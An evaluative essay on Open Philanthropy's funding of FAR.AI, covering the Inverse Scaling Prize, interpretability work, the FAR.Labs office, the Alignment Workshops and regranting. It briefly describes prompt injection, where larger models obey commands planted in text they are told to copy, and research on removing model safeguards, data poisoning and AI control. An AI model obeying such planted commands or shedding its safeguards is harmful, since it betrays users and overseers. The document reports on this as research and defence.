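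The organisers explained the contest's purpose in their launch post, *Announcing the Inverse Scaling Prize*. Developers train language models to predict text, and larger models reliably get better at it. If larger models get worse at something people care about, the training may be rewarding the wrong behaviour, and further scaling could make the problem worse. One commenter objected that GPT-3 was only built to imitate text, so an odd completion is not a failure. The organisers agreed that the model might not be at fault in such a case, but said its developers would be, for training it on the wrong objective or using it for the wrong job.

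Entrants submitted at least 300 examples of a task, along with results on several sizes of GPT-3. The organisers then tested the entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that nobody could win by finding a quirk of GPT-3. Because marking right answers as wrong can also make better models score worse, they hired people to check the answers. These people agreed with the official answers at least 98% of the time on every winning task. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports 99 submissions and sorts the winners by four suspected causes.

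| Suspected cause | Example | Error that larger models made | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised text outweighs the instructions | End a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy" | Ended it with "fonder" | GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model |
| Imitation of human mistakes | If having a pet means having a dog, and John has no dog, does it follow that he has no pet? | Answered "no" | GPT-4 was nearly perfect |
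| Confusion with an easier task | Is a beagle not a type of dog, or not a type of pigeon? | Ignored the "not" and chose "dog" | The largest PaLM model improved slightly but did worse than the smallest |
| Misleading examples in the prompt | Was a bet wise, given the odds, if it happened to pay off? | Judged the bet by its outcome | GPT-4 scored 100% |

The logic task about John's pet is weaker evidence than some of the others. Its right answer was always "yes", and models tended to score either 100% or 0%, which could reflect a preference for one word over the other as much as bad reasoning. More surprisingly, when a task asked models to copy a sentence containing a deliberate mistake, larger models were more likely to correct it. The problem was worse in some models trained specifically to follow instructions.

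No entry met the standard for a second prize or the grand prize. Many of the tasks showed a clear decline, but no entrant made a strong enough case that the failure would have serious real-world consequences.

Most of the declines also looked less permanent in larger models. Google researchers ran the eleven winning tasks on PaLM, a family of models with up to 540 billion parameters. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022), they reported that performance on six tasks fell and then recovered as the models got larger. McKenzie and colleagues counted seven, but noted that on three of these the larger PaLM models still did worse than the small ones. Adding one worked example to the prompt stopped or reversed the decline on every affected task.

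These reversals weaken the argument for the prize. If training rewarded the wrong behaviour, larger models should have kept getting worse. A better explanation for several of the tasks is that small models guess, medium-sized ones spot an easy wrong answer, and large ones can work out the right one. In late 2023 FAR.AI itself described the team's examples of inverse scaling as limited.

One task showed the opposite, more worrying pattern. Models had to repeat or capitalise sentences without obeying any commands inside them. Performance improved until models had used about 10²¹ arithmetic operations in training, then got worse as larger models began to follow the commands. Planting commands in text this way is called prompt injection, and it matters for any system that reads emails or web pages from strangers. McKenzie and colleagues expected the weakness to persist in larger models unless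 developers trained them to tell instructions apart from other text.

The contest has influenced later research more than one would expect from its small budget. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) builds on it with tasks where models become less accurate as they reason for longer before they answer. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 problems in standard benchmarks on which larger models do worse, across four model families. These make up between 3.9% and 11.3% of the problems in each benchmark. Some of them will be due to chance, since a search through many problems is bound to find a few that larger models happen to get wrong. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still uses the betting task to explain inverse scaling, although GPT-4 solved the task more than three years earlier.

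### Codebook features

The second interpretability grant, made in March 2023, funded a project led by Tamkin to develop a more interpretable alternative to the transformer, the neural network design used in leading language models.

*Codebook Features* (2023), by Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, is probably a result of the grants. Mohammad Taufeeque worked at FAR.AI, and the paper appeared seven months after the second grant. Its acknowledgements mention Tamkin's fellowship from Open Philanthropy but neither of the FAR.AI grants, so the connection is inferred from the people involved, the subject and the timing.

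A transformer passes information from layer to layer as long lists of numbers, known as activations. Each number can respond to several unrelated things, and none of them is ever completely off, which makes it hard to tell what the network is representing. Tamkin and colleagues forced the network to use a fixed vocabulary instead. They gave each chosen part of the network a codebook, a list of vectors called codes, and replaced its activations as follows:

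1. Compare the activation vector *a* with every code *c*, using cosine similarity, *a·c* / (|*a*||*c*|). This measures how closely the two point in the same direction.
2. Select the *k* codes with the highest similarity.
3. Pass on the sum of those *k* codes in place of *a*.

The codes have no meaning at first. The researchers added codebooks to a trained model and continued training it, so that it learned useful codes while adapting to the restriction. A second term in the training objective kept the codes close to the activations they replaced. Researchers can guess what a code represents from the passages that activate it, then test the guess by activating the code manually.

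The first test used number sequences from a simple machine with 100 possible states, each of which could lead to ten others. The layers under study had only 128 neurons, far too few to give a separate one to each state and each of the 686 combinations of a state and a following digit, but the codes separated them well. When a code for a particular state was active, the network was in that state 97.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.5% for the best single neuron. Replacing the code for one state with the code for another made the network predict almost as if it were in the second state.

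However, the codebooks had made the model in this analysis less accurate. Only 63.65% of its steps followed the machine's rules, compared with 96.77% for the original model. Activating 128 codes at once raised this to 95.82%, but a sum of 128 codes is much harder to read than a single code.

The method also worked on ordinary language. In a small model trained on children's stories, switching on the codes for "fire" raised the share of stories that mentioned fire from 2.5% to 100%. In a 410-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia articles, switching on codes for football raised mentions from 7.5% to 95%. With codebooks, the larger model predicted the next piece of text correctly 46.7% of the time, down from 50.5% without them. An unmodified 160-million-parameter model did equally well, so adding codebooks reduced accuracy about as much as making the model 60% smaller.

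Codebook models are modified transformers, so they fall short of the new architecture that the second grant described. Researchers soon became much more interested in sparse autoencoders, which express a model's activations as combinations of a few features without changing the model. Tamkin moved to Anthropic and co-authored one of the first large studies of that method, published in the same month as *Codebook Features*.

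### FAR.AI's other interpretability research

FAR.AI has continued its interpretability research without another Open Philanthropy grant specifically for that work. If Open Philanthropy funded any of the projects below, it most likely did so through general support.

In 2023 a team led by Nora Belrose developed the tuned lens, a tool that translates the activations at each layer of a language model into a prediction of the next word. Researchers can use it to see how the prediction develops from layer to layer. In one example, the tuned lens gave readable predictions before layer 21, while an older tool gave none until then. FAR.AI also began examining KataGo's activations to find the cause of its mistakes.

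In the longest-running project, FAR.AI studies how networks learn to plan. It is concerned that planning could help a system pursue the wrong goal in unfamiliar conditions, a danger that Beckstead and Bergal list. Its researchers chose a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level impossible to finish. The network learned by trial and error, without anyone programming it to plan.

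In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found a plan in the network's activations that predicted its moves about 50 steps ahead. The plan also influenced what the network did. At the start of a level, the network sometimes moved in circles, which gave it more time to compute before committing to a push. They found that training had encouraged this habit. They also got the network to solve puzzles much larger than any it had trained on.

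A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. Some of the network's activations form maps of the board, each tied to one direction. A high value on a square means that a box there will be pushed in that direction, and negative values mark obstacles. The network extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. This explanation is much more detailed than what the codebooks provided, but it covers only part of one small network in a game with simple rules. Language models have no board, so researchers would need another way to look for plans in them.

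## The Berkeley office, the workshops and the grants to other researchers

Open Philanthropy has given FAR.AI $25.0 million for an office, events, communications and grants to other researchers, about ten times as much as for named research projects. The $25.0 million is 42% of the total, even though it excludes the September 2025 grant, which covers both research and field-building. FAR.AI argued in December 2023 that AI safety was a small field for the size of the problem, and needed more contributors as well as more productive ones. The office is mostly meant to make existing researchers more productive, and the workshops to draw in new ones.

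### FAR.Labs

FAR.AI opened FAR.Labs in downtown Berkeley in March 2023. Open Philanthropy made its first grant for the office the same month, and Good Ventures lists that grant at $280,000. About six months later the office had roughly 30 members, most of them from four "anchor" organisations, according to *Announcing FAR Labs, an AI safety coworking space* (2023). FAR.AI was looking for one to three more organisations and a handful of independent researchers, to bring membership to between 40 and 50.

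By December 2023 FAR.Labs had about 40 members. *What's New at FAR.AI* lists FAR.AI, AI Impacts and MATS among the organisations there. AI Impacts is known for surveying researchers about the future of AI, and MATS pairs new safety researchers with mentors. Members get desks, meeting rooms, lunch and dinner, and a weekly seminar. Speakers in 2024 included Anca Dragan and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind and Sam Bowman of Anthropic.

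The second grant, $1,700,000 over three years from April 2024, comes to about $567,000 a year. With 40 members, that is about $14,000 each, before counting membership fees or other funding. If a researcher costs $125,000 a year to employ, the office would need to make that person about 11% more productive to justify the expense. That seems possible for someone who would otherwise work alone at home, but less likely for someone who already has a good office and colleagues.

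However, the grant may not have paid for members' desks. In 2023, FAR.AI planned for membership fees to cover the daily running of the office and for grants to pay for programmes, workshops and visitors. At the time, the office was running at cost or at a slight loss. FAR.AI still prices longer memberships to cover operating costs and lets visitors work there free for up to four weeks, according to *Programs*, its description of the office and its grantmaking.

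*FAR.AI 2024 Year in Review* (2024) reports more than 1,000 visitor-days that year, or about four visitors per working day. If a year of the grant had paid only for these visits, each visitor-day would have cost at most $567. The true figure must be lower, because FAR.AI also had to run seminars, residencies and retreats and pay staff. In December 2025, it advertised for a manager for the office at $90,000 to $125,000 a year, equal to 16% to 22% of the annual grant.

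The same advertisement, *Co-working Space Manager* (2025), gives the number of people working at FAR.Labs as over 40, so membership had barely changed in two years. FAR.AI's staff had grown from 12 to 30 in that time. If the count includes FAR.AI staff, as the 2023 count seems to have done, FAR.Labs may now have less room for outsiders than when Open Philanthropy made the second grant. Some FAR.AI staff work elsewhere, so the loss of room is probably smaller than the growth in staff implies.

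It's also unclear how much worse off the members would be without FAR.Labs. Berkeley has other places for people in AI safety to work, including Constellation, which runs its own programme for visiting fellows, and Lighthaven, which has hosted MATS. FAR.AI hopes that sharing an office will lead to collaborations, but in its updates it mostly reports the numbers of members, visitor-days and seminars. A list of projects that started with a conversation at FAR.Labs would be better evidence of collaboration, though some of the collaborators might have met anyway.

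### The Alignment Workshops

The first Alignment Workshop took place in San Francisco in February 2023. Researchers from AI companies and universities organised it, and 80 people attended, according to *Past Events*, FAR.AI's list of its meetings. Open Philanthropy then gave $166,500 for a two-day workshop in New Orleans that December, just before NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. About 140 researchers attended the workshop, so the grant was about $1,200 per attendee.

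Most later workshops were also held close to a major conference, which presumably saves on travel and helps attract machine learning researchers who wouldn't fly abroad for an AI safety event.

| Date | Place | Nearby conference | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2023 | San Francisco | – | 80 |
| Dec 2023 | New Orleans | NeurIPS | About 140 |
| Jul 2024 | Vienna | ICML | 129 |
| Oct 2024 | Santa Cruz, California | – | – |
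| Apr 2025 | Singapore | ICLR | Over 150 |
| Dec 2025 | San Diego | NeurIPS | Over 300 |
| Mar 2026 | London | – | Over 200 |
| Jul 2026 | Seoul | ICML | Nearly 200 |

The later attendance figures come from FAR.AI's write-ups, including *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024*, *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025*, *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* and *London Alignment Workshop 2026*. In its 2024 review, FAR.AI called the Vienna and Santa Cruz meetings its largest Alignment Workshops yet, although Vienna had fewer participants than New Orleans. FAR.AI may have been counting the roughly 250 people who came to an open social event after the Vienna workshop.

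In April 2024 Open Philanthropy moved from funding a single workshop to funding FAR.Futures, FAR.AI's events programme, with a grant of $1,800,000 over two years. A year later it added $6,650,000 for field-building, 40 times the New Orleans grant. FAR.AI has spent its events budget on many kinds of meeting and on permanent staff, so outsiders cannot work out the cost per person of the later workshops.

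The workshops combine talks with small discussion groups and one-to-one meetings. The Vienna workshop had 11 invited speakers and 12 short "lightning" talks, and nearly 100 people stayed for an informal extra day. Company researchers help choose the content. For example, the programme committee for the San Diego Alignment Workshop included people from OpenAI and Anthropic. In Seoul, conversations were off the record unless the participants agreed otherwise. This rule makes it easier for company employees to talk about unsolved problems, but harder for anyone else to find out what came of the conversations.

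The talks in Seoul were mostly about why current safety tests are unreliable. Noam Brown of OpenAI described a cybersecurity test on which GPT-5.5 scored 82% and its predecessor 79%. The older model had spent longer thinking, and the gap was much larger when both had the same thinking time. Brown wanted developers to test models at several levels of computing power before declaring them safe. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a nonprofit that develops open models, presented a way to make freely downloadable models safer by removing material on biological weapons from their training data. The models stayed much weaker on a biosecurity test even after further training meant to restore the knowledge.

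The speakers also included researchers from Alibaba and from Tsinghua and Fudan universities, the head of Korea's AI safety institute, and officials from Britain and the European Union. This mix is probably one of the series' main advantages over an ordinary academic conference. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* also mentions Jesse Hoogland's launch of Resolution, a new alignment organisation. The workshop gave Hoogland an audience of possible colleagues and funders, but Resolution would presumably exist without it.

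In November 2026 FAR.AI's *Events* page did not list the Bay Area workshop planned for this winter. It listed only two upcoming meetings, both for policymakers, in Brussels in February 2027 and Washington in April. The Bay Area workshop may be late, or FAR.AI may have dropped it, which would leave the series one short of the three promised this year. FAR.AI scheduled a smaller workshop for September with a local group in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The *Cambridge AI Research Directions (CAIRD) Workshop* was meant to interest academics at Harvard, MIT and other universities in specific safety problems.

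### Other events and communications

FAR.AI's other meetings are more specialised. Its policy conference in Washington brought together over 150 technical experts and policymakers in 2025 and over 200 in 2026. FAR.AI and Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group, ran a conference in Berkeley for 200 people on AI control, which means limiting the harm an AI system can do even if it is working against its operators. In February 2026 FAR.AI held a workshop on deception for about 25 researchers. Partners helped organise many of these events and may have shared the costs, so the events can't all be credited to Open Philanthropy's money.

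Some of the smaller meetings produced results easier to trace. In April 2024 FAR.AI brought together scientists who had independently arrived at similar ideas for giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees, and they wrote a joint paper on the approach. FAR.AI also hosted the Safe AI Forum, which convenes Chinese and Western scientists to agree on public statements about AI risk. The forum became an independent nonprofit in 2025, according to FAR.AI's *News* page. Both cases have only a weak link to the FAR.Futures grant. The guarantees workshop took place in the month of the award, so FAR.AI must have planned it earlier, and the first of the scientists' dialogues was in October 2023, before the award.

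The communications grant is $2,420,253 over two years from April 2025, or about $1.2 million a year, more than twice as much as the second FAR.Labs grant. At the end of 2023, FAR.AI had the equivalent of one and a half people working on communications. After the grant, it hired a head of communications and brand, as it announced in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025). A communications principal joined a few months later, and FAR.AI advertised for a digital media manager to help get its findings to policymakers, researchers and the public.

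FAR.AI also ran a workshop for journalists in Washington in November 2025 with the Tarbell Center, which supports reporting on AI. Better-informed reporting is a plausible benefit, but FAR.AI does not seem to have published audience figures or examples of coverage that improved. Part of the spending presumably promotes FAR.AI itself. This may be worthwhile, since a research group has more influence if officials have heard of it, but it makes the benefit to the wider field harder to judge.

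### Do the events change anyone's work?

Workshops can be worth funding even if few attendees move into AI safety. If one in every hundred people at the New Orleans workshop did so because of it, Open Philanthropy would have paid about $119,000 for each new researcher. That would be a very good use of money if the researcher then worked in the field for ten years. But nobody has shown whether the true rate is one in ten, one in a hundred or close to zero.

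FAR.AI's public evidence about the workshops is mostly attendance figures, recordings and praise from participants. Brad Knox of the University of Texas called the Alignment Workshop "the most productive academic event per unit of time" he had attended. Such comments show that some senior researchers value the workshops, but FAR.AI chose which ones to publish, so they are very weak evidence of what the typical participant thought.

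In January 2026 FAR.AI said its events had "convened thousands" of researchers and policymakers. Published attendance figures for the Alignment Workshops up to then total about 800, excluding Santa Cruz, and people who attended more than one workshop are counted each time. FAR.AI's other events could well bring total attendance into the thousands, but the number of different people is certainly lower.

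*My First AI Safety Workshop* (kyungeunlim, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what a participant got out of a workshop. The author, a former physicist who had worked in industry, attended the London meeting as a newcomer to the field. The author was developing ways to tell whether a model has lost dangerous knowledge or has only learned not to show it, and had three or four scheduled meetings a day. Two people separately recommended the same researcher, who then gave feedback on the project as if reviewing a paper. Someone else suggested a possible collaboration. The author left with a clearer idea of what the project needed to measure.

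This is good evidence that a workshop can improve someone's research, but weaker evidence that workshops create new researchers, because the author already had a place on a competitive AI safety fellowship. FAR.AI asks applicants about their experience of alignment work, and it accepted only about 15% of those who applied from that fellowship. This selection probably makes for better conversations, but it also favours people who would have stayed in the field anyway.

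Field-building is hard to measure because people change research topics slowly and for many reasons. FAR.AI can't be expected to measure its effect precisely, but it should still collect basic evidence. The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, surveyed participants after a workshop on measuring wellbeing in March 2026 and published the answers partly for grantmakers. Its *Post-Workshop Survey Results* reports that nine of about 27 participants responded and, on average, rated the event better than 71% of others they had attended. The sample is tiny, and people who liked the event may have been more likely to reply, but a funder can at least see what the respondents thought.

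FAR.AI turns away so many applicants that it could do a much better study. It could compare people it narrowly accepted with people it narrowly rejected, counting how many in each group were publishing on AI safety two years later. It may already survey participants and send the results privately to Open Philanthropy. The $6,650,000 grant came after several workshops, which suggests that Open Philanthropy liked them, though its staff could have formed that opinion by attending rather than from survey results.

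### The $12 million for other researchers

In June 2024 Open Philanthropy gave FAR.AI $12,000,000 for regranting, its second-largest grant to the organisation. The usual argument for regranting is that specialists know which people and ideas are promising before a large foundation does. FAR.AI's researchers can judge technical proposals themselves, and they meet many possible recipients through its workshops and office. Letting them choose recipients also makes the field depend a little less on the tastes of Open Philanthropy's evaluators.

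FAR.AI considers only researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record, citing its limited capacity to evaluate proposals. Nominations save staff from reading hundreds of weak applications, which makes them sensible for a small programme. But limited capacity is an awkward explanation for a $12 million programme, since one of the main reasons to use a regranter is to evaluate more research. Nomination also favours people whom established experts already know.

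In mid-2026 *Grantmaking*, FAR.AI's page about the programme, listed four projects:

- Nicholas Tomlin of UC Berkeley is trying to explain the decisions of superhuman AI systems, especially in chess and Go. The project uses weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a more capable model learns from a less capable one and ends up better than its teacher.
- Wenbo Guo of UC Santa Barbara is building automated tools to test language models against attacks, both during training and once they are in use.
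- Ashwinee Panda of the University of Maryland is looking for ways to stop people from removing a model's safeguards. The attacks include writing the start of a harmful answer for the model to continue, and retraining it on harmful examples.
- Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich is studying several weaknesses, including corrupted training data, hidden instructions in the text a model reads, and the theft of models. The project also tests whether a system's answers are consistent with each other.

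The last three projects are about security, and the first uses Go, so all four are close to FAR.AI's own research. Its staff are best qualified to choose projects in those areas, but the programme has therefore done little to fund neglected topics. Tramèr already led a well-known security group, so Open Philanthropy hardly needed a regranter's local knowledge to find it.

FAR.AI has not published the size of the four grants, and its page lists no papers that came from them. If they had used all $12 million, they would average $3 million each, which is implausibly large for such projects. The AI Safety Fund is a better guide. The Frontier Model Forum announced 11 recipients for it, sharing just over $5 million. At that average, four grants would cost about $1.8 million, or 15% of FAR.AI's regranting money. That would leave about $10 million either unspent or granted to recipients who aren't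 on the list.

By November 2026, more than two years after the award, FAR.AI had still not held the promised open calls. It had updated the programme's description to use Open Philanthropy's new name, but the four projects were the same and it still planned to invite public applications "soon". The AI Safety Fund, by contrast, selected its 11 recipients through several public calls for proposals.

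Open Philanthropy also showed that it could fund researchers directly. In *A Call for AI Safety Research*, it expected to spend about $40 million over five months on anything from access to AI models to launching a new organisation. At that rate, it would have given out $12 million in about six weeks. Regranting through FAR.AI added another round of selection and so far seems to have been much slower.

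FAR.AI may reasonably have decided that the open call was already reaching the best applicants, and that holding the money was better than funding weaker projects. Some recipients may also have asked for privacy or not finalised their agreements. But research money loses value while it is unspent, particularly in a field that changes this quickly. If FAR.AI has given its funder good reasons for waiting, it could also share them with researchers who hope to apply.

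A table of recipients, amounts and dates would answer most of these questions. The tax returns FAR.AI has posted on *We are committed to transparency* go up to 2024, so they cover only the first six months after the award. The 2025 return should show how much FAR.AI paid in grants during the programme's first full year.
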